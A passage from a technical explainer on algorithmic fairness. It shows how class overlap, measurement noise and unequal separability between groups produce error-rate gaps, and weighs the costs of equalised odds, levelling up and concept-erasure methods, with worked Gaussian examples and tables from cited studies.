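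The researchers trace the difference to how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. Averaging helps only where the networks make different mistakes, so it can help a group more if they disagree more on it. To test this, the researchers trained networks to tell shirts from T-shirts using pairs of pictures. In one group, each pair showed the same picture twice, and in the other, each pair showed two different garments of the same type. Different networks could learn to rely on different pictures in the second group, and only that group benefited from the ensemble.

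The experiment also resembles a separability disparity, because two different pictures carry more information than one picture and its copy. If the harder group's errors come mostly from noise and the easier group's mostly from variance, any method that reduces variance, including collecting more data, will widen the gap between them. The wider gap need not leave anyone in the harder group worse off. Schweighofer and colleagues found that separate thresholds for each group could bring unfairness back to the level of a single network while keeping the ensemble's accuracy.

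### Equal noise with unequal effects

A model can make larger errors on one group than another even with unlimited data and equally accurate measurements for everyone. Khani and Liang (2020) prove this for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. They suppose that an outcome y depends on a true feature z in the same way in both groups, with slope β, but that the model receives only x = z + u. The measurement error u has mean zero and the same variance σ_u² for everyone.

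Measurement error flattens the fitted line. Writing σ_z² for the variance of z across the whole population, the fitted slope is (1 − Λ) × β, where

Λ = σ_u² / (σ_z² + σ_u²)

Predictions therefore move towards the population average. They are too low on average for a group with high values and too high for a group with low values. The gap in the average signed error is |Λβ × Δμ|, where Δμ is the difference between the group means. The gap in squared error is

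|(Λβ)² × Δσ² − (p₁ − p₀) × (Λβ × Δμ)²|

Here Δσ² is the difference between the groups' variances, and p₁ and p₀ are their shares of the population.

In the paper's example, y equals z and the measurement error has variance 1. The larger group has two thirds of the people, with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The smaller group has mean 4 and variance 1. The formulas give these squared errors, all with unlimited data:

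| Prediction | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line, original group sizes | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| One line, groups weighted equally | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Best possible prediction for each group | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The last row shows the noise, as Chen and colleagues define it. It differs between the groups because the smaller group's true values vary more, even though the measurement error is the same for both. Noise accounts for 0.17 of the original gap of 0.26, and the other 0.09 is bias, because the model must use one line for both groups. More data of the same kind would not change any of these figures.

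Equal weighting almost closes the gap by lowering the smaller group's error and raising the larger group's. The remaining gap of 0.03 is below the noise gap of 0.17 only because the larger group's error is now more than twice what it could be. A model that receives the group as an input has smaller errors in both groups, but it predicts different outcomes for people with the same true value.

Khani and Liang also added equal noise to three real datasets. For crime rates in American communities, the gap in squared error grew with the noise. For law students' grades, noise widened the gap between racial groups when the model did not receive race, but it hardly affected the gap between men and women, whose features have similar averages and variances.

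Equal measurement error can create a separability disparity in classification too. Suppose the true feature is −0.5 for negatives and +0.5 for positives in one group, and −1.5 and +1.5 in the other. With perfect measurement, a threshold of 0 classifies everyone correctly. Adding normally distributed error with variance 1 to every reading produces the Gaussian example.

### Complexity measures as an early warning

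Some signs of a gap are visible before anyone trains the final model. In *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator*, Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) calculated standard measures of classification difficulty separately for each group, including the share of cases close to the boundary between the classes. They looked for rules of the form "if this measure differs by more than 0.1 between groups, a fairness metric will also differ by more than 0.1".

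In 73 synthetic datasets, a difference in the share of borderline cases was a good predictor of a TPR gap under logistic regression. Ten of the 11 datasets with such a difference had a TPR gap, compared with 38% of all the datasets. The relationship was much weaker in 30 real datasets, where six of the nine with such a difference had a TPR gap, compared with half of all the datasets.

The most common warning sign was a difference in class imbalance, which mostly predicted violations of demographic parity. This prediction adds little information, because a reasonably accurate model flags more people in a group with more positives. The method also uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show which group will fare worse. It can help a researcher decide where to look, but it can't determine whether the cause is noise, bias or variance.

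### Separating the two parts of a gap

A researcher with enough data from each group can combine the comparison of Bell and Sagun with the learning curves of Chen and colleagues:

1. Draw equally many cases from each group, with the same share of positives, and train a separate model on each group.
2. Train one model of the same kind on the combined cases, and test it on the same held-out people.
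3. Compare the gaps, repeating both steps with new random draws.
4. Repeat the separate training with larger and larger samples, and extrapolate each group's error.

With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Training | Error, harder group | Error, easier group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 25% | 11% | 14 points |
| Separate | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| Separate, extrapolated to unlimited data | 18% | 10% | 8 points |

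Joint training adds 4 points to the gap here, an amplification factor of 1.4, and limited data adds another 2. The remaining 8 points are the best estimate of the part that lies in the features, but they may still include model bias. Trying other kinds of model helps to check this. If a more flexible model levels off at a lower error in the harder group, some of the 8 points were bias. If very different models all level off at about the same errors, class overlap is the likelier explanation.

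The joint model trains on more cases than either separate model, which can hide amplification when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues found in early tests that separate models had higher error rates in both groups, because each had less training data. Training the joint model on a sample no larger than one group's shows how much of its advantage comes from the extra data.

The result also depends on the error measure. In the Gaussian example with 17% positives and unlimited data, the gap in overall error is about 12 points whether or not the groups share a model, so the amplification factor is close to 1. But the TPR gap is 69 points with separate models and 38 with a shared one, because the separate model for the harder group flags very few people. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this, so the FPR and FNR should also be reported at each step.

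## What equal error rates cost when one group is harder to classify

When class overlap causes part of a gap in error rates, an organisation can still equalise the rates by adjusting its decisions after training. Hardt and colleagues worked out the most accurate way to do this. Their method does not change the trained model. It uses only each person's score and group, and randomises some decisions where necessary.

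### The region under both ROC curves

A threshold places a group at one point on its ROC curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds places the group on the straight line between their points, and flagging people without looking at their scores places it on the diagonal. A decision maker can combine these options to reach any point between the diagonal and the group's curve (with straight lines drawn across any dips in the curve), but nothing above it.

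Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, so they must share a point on or below both ROC curves. If the curves cross, an ordinary threshold for each group can place both at the crossing, though the error rates there may be undesirable. If one curve lies below the other throughout, the harder group can keep an ordinary threshold, but the classifier must make extra errors on the easier group to bring it down to the lower curve.

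The same reasoning applies when only the decisions are available and not the scores. An adjustment can then only set, for each group, the probability of flagging someone the model flagged and the probability of flagging someone it cleared. Suppose the invented bank leaves its decisions on younger applicants unchanged, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 7%. To give older applicants the same rates, it would have to randomly ignore 26% of its fraud flags in that group and randomly flag 5% of the people it had cleared. It would then catch 60 of the 100 frauds in that group instead of 80, and refuse 63 genuine customers instead of 27.

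Adding a fairness penalty during training cannot avoid this loss of accuracy. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of a positive given the features and the group, adjusting it after training produces the most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds. If the score is only close to that probability, the adjusted rule is close to the most accurate one.

### Five rules for the Gaussian example

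In the Gaussian example, where one feature separates the classes by three standard deviations in the easier group and by one in the harder group, the options look like this:

| Rule | FPR, harder group | FPR, easier group | FNR, harder group | FNR, easier group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate for each group | 30.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Equalised odds | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
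| Equal TPR, lowest average error | 52.1% | 2.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 21.0% |
| Equal TPR, harder group's rule unchanged | 30.9% | 0.6% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 23.3% |
| Equal TPR, easier group's rule unchanged | 69.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.3% |

Under equalised odds, the harder group keeps its threshold of 0. Reversing each of the easier group's decisions with probability q changes that group's error rate to

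0.067 × (1 − q) + 0.933 × q

This reaches 30.9% when q is about 0.28. The decision maker could instead toss a fair coin for everyone in the easier group whose x lies between −1.8 and 1.8. That gives the same error rates and doesn't change decisions in the clearest cases, but it means deciding 62% of the group's cases by coin toss. Both methods raise the average error by 12 percentage points without improving decisions for anyone in the harder group.

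Equal TPR alone is much cheaper and needs no randomness. If the harder group's threshold is t, the easier group's must be t + 1. The average error is lowest when

e^(−t) + e^(−3t − 3) = 2

which gives thresholds of about −0.55 and 0.45. Both groups then have a TPR of 85%, and the average error is only about 2 points above the minimum. But the FPR gap doubles, from 24 points to almost 50. In lending, that means more loans for the harder group, including more to people who will default. In fraud detection, it means that the bank turns away more than half of the group's genuine applicants.

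### Who bears the cost

Hardt and colleagues used their American credit scores to calculate how much profit a lender would make under each of these criteria. They assumed the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds also made it slightly harder for people in every group who would repay to get a loan.

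Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit as partly beneficial, because it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions. In the Gaussian example, finding features that separate the harder group as well as the easier one would reduce the average error by 12 points without a fairness rule and by 24 points under equalised odds. If the harder group made up only 1% of the population, the same features would reduce the error by about a quarter of a point without the rule and still by 24 points with it. This incentive works only if better features exist and the organisation suffers from its own mistakes. In a hospital, much of the harm from a wrong diagnosis falls on the patient. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and data first, and adjusting decisions only when that is no longer possible.

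Randomised decisions also raise their own moral problem. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) assesses randomisation separately from group-specific thresholds. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* draws on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness to argue that a lottery is sometimes fairer than a threshold. That argument gives equalised odds only limited support here, because the lottery applies only to the group that is easier to classify and is meant to match the other group's errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about not being treated as one should be. A customer whom the bank cleared and then refused at random has the second kind of complaint, even if both groups face the same error rates.

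### Why unequal separability creates a trade-off

Dutta and colleagues quantify the loss from equalizing error rates using Chernoff information, their measure of separability. They describe an error rate by an exponent E, which guarantees that the rate is at most e^(−E), so a larger exponent means fewer errors. A group's Chernoff information is the largest exponent that its FPR and FNR can have at the same time. It is 1/8 in the harder group and 9/8 in the easier one.

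Dutta and colleagues' first theorem shows that if both groups have the same Chernoff information, the most accurate rule for each group produces equal FNR exponents, so equal opportunity in this sense requires no loss of accuracy. If the values differ, the most accurate rules have unequal exponents, and equalising them makes at least one group's rule less accurate than it could be. In the last two rows of the table, keeping the harder group's rule raises the easier group's error from 6.7% to 15.7%, while keeping the easier group's rule raises the harder group's error from 30.9% to 37.9%. Dutta and colleagues consider the second option because people often see deliberately reducing accuracy for the better-served group as active harm.

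The exponents are only a rough guide to actual error rates. In the harder group, an exponent of 1/8 guarantees only that the error rate is below 88%, while the true rate is 30.9%. Two groups with equal exponents can also have somewhat different error rates. The theorem explains where the trade-off comes from, but finding its size requires calculating the error rates directly.

### Ideal distributions without a trade-off

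Dutta and colleagues go on to argue that the trade-off disappears if we measure accuracy on different data. Their second theorem starts from the rule in the table's last row, which lowers the harder group's threshold to −1. It constructs "ideal" feature distributions for the harder group, under which this rule is the most accurate one and the Chernoff information equals the easier group's. The construction keeps the distribution of the positives, P₁, and changes that of the negatives, P₀, to one proportional to

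P₀(x)^(1 − w) × P₁(x)^w

In the Gaussian example, this moves the mean of the harder group's negatives from −0.5 to −0.5 + w. With w = −2, the mean becomes −2.5, three standard deviations below the mean of the positives. On the ideal data, a threshold of −1 then gives an FPR and an FNR of 6.7%, the same as in the easier group. On the real data, the same threshold wrongly flags 69.1% of the harder group's negatives.

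The theorem proves that such distributions exist, but not that they describe anything real. Dutta and colleagues suggest that they may represent people's true characteristics, of which the recorded features are a noisy version. This interpretation assumes that the true characteristics involve no trade-off and that they separate the classes in both groups as well as the recorded features do in the easier group. In the example, the ideal data imply that the records overstate x by 2 on average for the harder group's negatives and are correct for its positives. Remeasuring a sample of people with a better instrument could test this.

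Other versions of the ideal data are just as easy to construct, and they lead to different rules. Giving the harder group means of −1.5 and +1.5 would also make it as separable as the easier one, but the best threshold would then be 0, which leaves the TPR gap on the real data at 24 points. If random measurement error caused the overlap, the ideal data would be the error-free readings of −0.5 and +0.5, and the best threshold would again be 0.

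Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distributions are not unique, and propose choosing a pair close to the real data. Their procedure requires the fair rule to be optimal, but does not require the groups to be equally separable. Among normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the closest pair that makes −1 the best threshold has means of −1.5 and −0.5. Both classes have moved down by one unit, so they overlap as much as before.

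Choosing between these ideals therefore requires evidence about what caused the overlap. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), which concerns punishment, offers a test that could help. Evidence passes if it would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustices. In the paper's examples, a predictive policing algorithm fails and a camera-based system passes. An ideal distribution is a claim about what the features would look like in such a world. If banks have kept poorer records on one group because they long refused to serve it, there is a case for an ideal with more separable classes. If a disease produces fainter signs in one sex for biological reasons, removing injustice would not make the classes more separable. Even a well-supported ideal doesn't change the records the model has to work with, or the number of real people it wrongly flags.

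### Whether less informative features are a form of discrimination

Economists have linked unequally informative signals to discrimination since the 1970s. Edmund Phelps (1972) and later Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain (1977) considered an employer who hires on the basis of a test that measures ability less reliably in one group. The employer's best estimate of an applicant's ability is

group average + r × (test score − group average)

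where r is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects ability. Suppose both groups have an average ability of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and r is 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other. An applicant who scores 120 gets an estimate of 116 in the first group and 108 in the second. An employer who wants an estimate of at least 110 hires 13% of the first group and 6% of the second, although 16% of each have that much ability. With a low bar the order reverses: an estimate of at least 90 admits 87% of the first group and 94% of the second.

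Even an unprejudiced employer would act as in this example if the test were worse for one group. Aigner and Cain doubted that this alone amounts to discrimination between groups, because if wages follow the estimates, each group's average pay still matches its average ability. They could explain lower average pay by assuming that employers dislike risk and pay less for workers whose ability is more uncertain.

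*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) rejects error-rate gaps as evidence of unfairness. If a decision maker flags everyone whose probability of being positive exceeds a single threshold, error rates will usually differ between groups in which these probabilities are distributed differently. Error rates count people far from the threshold, about whom there is little doubt, as well as people close to it. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a gap therefore reflects the distributions of risk more than the quality of the decisions.

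In the Gaussian example, a threshold of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability in both groups, so both face the same standard. But 67% of the harder group have a probability between 25% and 75%, compared with 10% of the easier group, so the classifier makes more mistakes on the harder group.

In the Gaussian example, where both groups have the same prevalence, equalised odds gives both a precision of 69%. This reduces accuracy, since the easier group's precision would otherwise be 93%. The loss is not due to unequal prevalence, which would rule out having both equal precision and equal error rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves this from the identity that links them.

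The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended a similar view with a thought experiment about coins. In a simplified version, half the people in one room have coins that land heads 60% of the time, and the other half have coins that land heads 40% of the time. In a second room, the figures are 90% and 10%. Someone who knows each coin's bias and always predicts the likelier side will be wrong 40% of the time in the first room and 10% in the second. Predicting this way does not seem to wrong anyone in the first room.

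In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model can be morally criticized for performing worse for a systematically disadvantaged group, whatever its later effects. In notes on the paper, Lazar gives the example of exam-monitoring software that works worse for people with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal. Hedden's case has no background of injustice, and an innocent statistical fact fully explains the gap. Lazar and Stone's criticism therefore depends on why the features are less informative about one group.

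Error rates alone cannot show why one group is harder to classify. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with the same joint distribution of score, group and outcome, so no test based on these three can distinguish them. In one, the score relies partly on a stand-in for the group, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it relies only on wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. These groups differ in location and prevalence, not overlap, but the same limit applies to overlap, because faulty cameras and inherently random outcomes can produce the same ROC curves. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

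Other critics question how bias is defined and measured. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* notes that definitions of bias often presuppose a theory of distributive justice. Without such a theory, it is unclear why every adverse effect on a historically wronged group must be wrong. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen disputes the rival standard of calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same probability in every group. He argues that in ordinary hiring we don't regard a lack of calibration as enough to show unfair bias. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that we can learn much from such statistics about what happens to people, and would assess a system within the organisation that uses it.

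The case for calling a separability gap unfair is strongest when an institution caused it or could fix it cheaply, for example by buying a better camera. That case is much weaker when people have already looked for better features and found none.

### The levelling-down objection

Equalised odds in the Gaussian example makes one group worse off and helps nobody. Derek Parfit raised this problem, known as the levelling-down objection, against the view that inequality is bad in itself. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies the objection to fairness measures, many of which achieve equality by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. The paper proposes "levelling up" instead, by requiring a minimum rate, such as a minimum TPR, for every group.

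In the Gaussian example, requiring a TPR of at least 80% lowers the harder group's threshold from 0 to −0.34 and leaves the easier group's unchanged. The harder group's TPR rises from 69% to 80%, and the average error rises only from 18.8% to 19.3%. But the harder group's FPR also rises, from 31% to 44%, so the extra false positives all fall on the group the requirement was meant to help. With this feature, the harder group could not also meet a maximum FPR of 20%, because its TPR at that FPR is only 56%.

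*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up does not specify which rate should have a minimum, just as egalitarianism does not specify what should be equal. The choice matters when the classes overlap, because raising one rate worsens another. The paper also distinguishes levelling up from minimax fairness, which minimises the error of the worst-off group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains that minimax fairness counts only inaccuracy as a harm, while levelling up can count a low TPR or a low selection rate. In the Gaussian example, the harder group already has its lowest possible error at a threshold of 0, so minimax fairness would leave the whole gap.

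Limited resources can make some levelling down unavoidable. Suppose a clinic can call back only half of the people it screens, the same share that a threshold of 0 flags in the Gaussian example. Equalising the TPRs within that limit raises the harder group's TPR from 69% to 78.5% but lowers the easier group's from 93% to 78.5%. *Resource-constrained Fairness* distinguishes this from levelling down that a fairness method itself causes. Here the easier group's loss at least frees places for patients in the harder group, which the random reversals under equalised odds do not do.

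Defenders of equality can reply that levelling down improves a situation in one respect, even if they do not recommend it overall. Martin O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that we first need an account of the different ways in which inequality can be bad. For instance, if unequal error rates mark one group as second-class customers, equal rates may have a value that error counts leave out. But making random mistakes about another group probably would not remove the insult.

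A more practical reply is to define fairness so that it rules out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) requires equality but also sets a baseline for each group that its outcomes may not fall below. Whether a rule can meet this definition depends on which outcomes count. If only TPR matters, the last row of the table meets it, because the harder group rises to the easier group's level. If the overall error rate matters, no rule can meet it, because each group already has the lowest error its features allow.

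### An accounting identity for unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation that connects several fairness criteria with accuracy. It applies to any score that is calibrated across the whole population, so that, for example, 30% of all people with a score of 0.3 are positive:

B + C = MSE × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)]

B is the difference between the groups in the average score of people with the same label, weighted over positives and negatives. C is the difference between the groups in the actual share of positives among people with the same score, weighted over all scores. MSE is the mean squared error of the score. The square bracket is the difference between group 1's share of the positives and its share of the negatives. If these shares are 60% and 40% and the MSE is 0.2, then B and C must add up to 0.04. Halving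 the MSE would halve this total, while a method that leaves the MSE unchanged can only move unfairness between B and C.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS and three other standard datasets. As they gave the models more features, MSE and total unfairness fell together, closely following the equation. They then tried methods from two fairness toolkits and a penalty on unequal scores among positives. Methods that improved one criterion tended to worsen another. A stronger penalty, for example, brought the positives' scores closer together but made calibration differ more between groups. Total unfairness grew as accuracy fell.

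The equation is less useful when the groups differ only in separability, because differences in opposite directions cancel. With equal prevalence, the square bracket is zero, so the total is zero however accurate the score is. If the score in the Gaussian example is the true probability of a positive, positives average 0.60 in the harder group and 0.90 in the easier one, while negatives average 0.40 and 0.10, respectively. The harder group's positives score 0.30 lower than the easier group's and its negatives score 0.30 higher, so the differences sum to zero.

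Better accuracy can widen such a gap. Suppose new features move the easier group's means from ±1.5 to ±2 and leave the harder group's means unchanged. The average error falls from 18.8% to 16.6%, but the gap between the groups' error rates grows from 24 percentage points to almost 29, and the total in the equation stays at zero.

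## Removing group information from features while keeping the signal

An organisation can change the features before the model uses them, instead of adjusting decisions after training. Deleting the protected attribute is rarely enough, because other features often reveal it. Methods known as fair representation learning or concept erasure transform all the features into a new set, called a representation, that reveals less about the group but still predicts the label. People often call this "decorrelating" the features from the group. That word can mean any of three conditions, and two of them can be fully met without shrinking a gap caused by class overlap.

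### Zero correlation, full independence and same-label independence

Write R for the representation. The weakest condition is zero linear correlation with the group:

Cov(R, A) = 0

With two groups, this means that both have the same average R. Linear residuals do this by subtracting the average for the person's group from each feature, which requires knowing everyone's group when the model is in use. LEACE, a widely used alternative, requires the group only during set-up. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), it removes the one direction in the features along which the groups' averages differ, and otherwise changes the features as little as possible. Afterwards, no linear model can predict the group better than a constant guess on the set-up data, but a nonlinear model may still do so.

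Full independence is stricter, because the whole distribution of R must be the same in every group:

P(R | A) = P(R)

For a single feature, quantile matching achieves this by replacing each value with its rank within the person's own group, so the median becomes 0.5 in both groups. With many features, a common method is to train the model against an adversary. One network, g, transforms the features, a second, h, predicts the label from the result, and the adversary, k, tries to guess the group. Writing L for the prediction loss, training solves

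min over g and h, max over k: L(h(g(X)), Y) − λ × L(k(g(X)), A)

The adversary is trained to minimize its loss, while g is trained to increase that loss without spoiling label prediction. The weight λ determines how much label prediction can worsen in exchange for a higher adversary loss.

Same-label independence compares only people who have the same label:

P(R | Y, A) = P(R | Y)

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses two adversaries to remove group information from R within each label. One predicts the group among positives, and the other predicts it among negatives. A penalty on the distance between the groups' distributions of R, measured separately for each label, can replace the adversaries. Both methods need the label during training but not when the model is in use.

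A model that uses only R satisfies demographic parity under full independence and equalised odds under same-label independence. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses the usual names for these criteria, "independence" and "separation".

### Effects on the Gaussian example

In the Gaussian example, the easier group's average x is 1 higher than the harder group's among positives and 1 lower among negatives. These differences cancel, so x averages 0 in both groups and is uncorrelated with group. Taking residuals therefore leaves x unchanged.

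The feature still contains information about the group because the easier group's values are more spread out. Guessing "easier group" whenever x is above 1.23 or below −1.23 is right 67% of the time. Quantile matching removes this information but doesn't change the best decisions. The median is 0 in both groups, so a rank of 0.5 always corresponds to x = 0. The model flags the same half of each group as it did before matching, so demographic parity already held.

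An adversary would not close the gap either. If g keeps only whether x is above or below 0, the model still has all it needs to make its best decisions, but the adversary can't predict the group better than chance, because half of each group lies on each side.

Same-label independence closes the gap. One way to achieve it is to divide x by 3 in the easier group and add random noise with variance 8/9. That group's positives and negatives then have means of +0.5 and −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, exactly like the harder group's. Every classifier that uses the transformed feature has the same error rates in both groups, and the best one misclassifies 30.9% of each. The added noise removes most of the easier group's signal without adding any to the harder group's.

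The result is worse if the model isn't given group membership. The most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds using x alone flags people whose x is between 0 and 2.03 or below −2.03, and clears everyone else. It gets the clearest cases wrong because most people with extreme values belong to the easier group. Its error rate is 36.6% in both groups, so even the harder group is worse off than before.

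| Condition and method | Error, harder group | Error, easier group | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feature | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Zero correlation, residuals | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Full independence, quantile matching | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Same-label independence, group known | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Same-label independence, group unknown | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Quantile matching changes decisions at other thresholds. A shared threshold of 1 flags 26.8% of all people, 35% of the easier group and 19% of the harder one. Flagging the top 26.8% of each group instead narrows the TPR gap from 38 percentage points to 11 and widens the FPR gap from 6 points to 11. This again moves each group along its existing ROC curve, because ranking people within their own group preserves their order.

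Taking residuals, which subtracts each group's average from a feature, is useful when the groups have equal prevalence and differ only in location, like the blood marker that runs higher in one sex. With unequal prevalence, it can create a gap in error rates. Suppose both groups have the harder group's feature distribution within each class, but 50% of the first group and 27% of the second are positive. A group-blind model has equal error rates in the two groups. But the second group's average is −0.23, only because it has fewer positives, so taking residuals raises everyone in it by 0.23. At a threshold of 0, its false positive rate is then 39%, compared with 31% in the first group.

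### More powerful erasure methods

Much recent work tries to remove group information that nonlinear models could still recover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) looks for a projection of the features that makes the groups' distributions indistinguishable. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, change the features gradually and track how much useful information is lost. They find that less is lost when erasure starts from the representations of more capable models.

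*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it. Under the paper's assumptions, erasure is perfect if the compressed version is independent of the group and the original can be reconstructed perfectly from the compressed version and the group together. Ranks in the Gaussian example meet both conditions, because a person's rank and group together determine x. Even perfect erasure in this sense would leave the 24-point gap.

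He et al. show why removing group information from features across the whole population can leave it in place among people with the same label. The overall covariance between features and group is the sum of a part from positives, a part from negatives, and a part that arises because features and group are both related to the label. Erasure makes this sum zero. If prevalence differs between groups and the features still separate the classes on average, the third part is not zero, so the other two must offset it. Some linear information about the group must therefore remain among people with the same label.

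At equal prevalence the third part disappears, but the other two can still cancel each other, as in the Gaussian example. He and colleagues give a simpler case in which label and group are independent coin tosses and R records only whether they match. R alone gives no information about the group, but the group can be determined exactly from R and the label together.

He and colleagues developed TC-LEACE, which removes linear group information among positives and among negatives. With one feature, as in the Gaussian example, it would have to erase that feature. With hundreds of features it removes at most two directions, which may reduce accuracy only slightly if the classes also differ in other directions. In chest X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost with LEACE. However, He and colleagues designed it to protect privacy and did not test whether it equalises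 error rates.

### The lower bound on error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that demographic parity sets a minimum for the groups' combined error when prevalence differs. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two prevalences and f for the share of each group that the model flags. If 30% of a group are positive and the model flags 20%, it must miss at least 10% of the group. A group's error rate is therefore at least the difference between its prevalence and f, and adding the two groups gives

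error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − f| + |p₁ − f| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

In the American census records, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. If a model flags equal shares of both groups, their error rates must add up to at least 19.6%, so at least one group's error rate is 9.8% or more. If the shares are only approximately equal, the minimum total falls by the difference between them.

When prevalence is equal, the bound is zero. A perfect classifier would then flag equal shares of both groups, so demographic parity does not by itself force any errors. The bound leaves out errors that come from overlapping features. In the Gaussian example, the two error rates add up to 37.6% even though the bound is zero.

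Zhao and Gordon also prove that the difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three terms: the noise in both groups, the distance between their feature distributions, and the disagreement between their best decision rules. Full independence removes only the second term. If g keeps only the sign of x in the Gaussian example, the last two terms are zero, but the noise term is 37.6%, so the limit still allows a gap of 24 points.

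### How a penalty weight trades accuracy for equality

The weight λ lets a developer choose a compromise. Training the same network with different weights produces a series of models, and plotting the gap of each against its accuracy traces a curve. Zhao and Gordon did this on the census records with an adversary that tried to guess each person's sex:

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Difference in share flagged | Difference in error rate |
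|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points | 11.6 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points | 10.6 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |

Raising the adversary's weight to 5 removed most of the difference in the shares flagged and increased overall error by less than a percentage point. Raising it to 50 added 3.5 points of error and barely reduced the difference further. The lower bound doesn't explain this extra error, because the groups' error rates already added up to 27.5% without an adversary, well above the minimum of 19.6%. A very large weight probably makes the network discard useful information too. The difference in error rates barely changed at any weight, as one would expect if most of it comes from noise.

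With a penalty on unequal error rates, the cost in the Gaussian example is easy to calculate. Write G for the average of the TPR gap and the FPR gap. When the model knows the group, the lowest possible average error is

30.9% − G/2

Closing the gap between the groups by one percentage point raises the average error by half a point. If training minimises the average error plus λ × G², where G is the gap and both are measured as fractions, the minimum is at G = 1/(4λ) once λ exceeds about 1.03. Setting λ to 2 leaves a gap of 12.5 points and an average error of 24.6%, and setting it to 5 leaves a gap of 5 points and an average error of 28.4%. The harder group's error rate is 30.9% at every value of λ.

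Zhao and colleagues' pair of adversaries reduced the gap in equalised odds on both the census records and the COMPAS records of criminal reoffending. One version also gives the error rates on positives and negatives equal importance, regardless of class size. On the census records, it almost eliminated the difference in overall error rates at the highest weight, but it made many more errors in total because only a quarter of the people are positive. On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly equal in size, this version lost the least accuracy of the fairness methods tested, although all of them lost more as the weight increased.

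Equal error rates for each label do not guarantee equal overall accuracy. Under equalised odds, Zhao and colleagues show, the difference in overall error is

|p₀ − p₁| × |FPR − FNR|

This is zero whenever prevalence is equal, so the Gaussian example needs no extra step.

### Testing the two kinds of independence on the same data

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared full and same-label independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To create large differences in prevalence, they removed half of the positives from one group, which in the tabular data was the group that already had fewer. These are results for the strongest settings, averaged over three training runs:

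| Task | AUC, ordinary | AUC, full | AUC, same-label | Equalised odds gap, ordinary | Gap, full | Gap, same-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American census | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 28 points | 40 points | 8 points |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 points | 31 points | 3 points |
| Crime in communities | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 20 points | 28 points | 28 points |
| Credit default | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 8 points | 14 points | 1 point |
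| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15 points | 11 points | 4 points |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 9 points | 5 points | 1 point |

Full independence reduced AUC in every task and widened the equalised odds gap in four of the seven. Same-label independence narrowed that gap in six tasks and never reduced AUC by more than 0.03. It did not narrow the gap on the crime data, where one cell had fewer than 80 cases.

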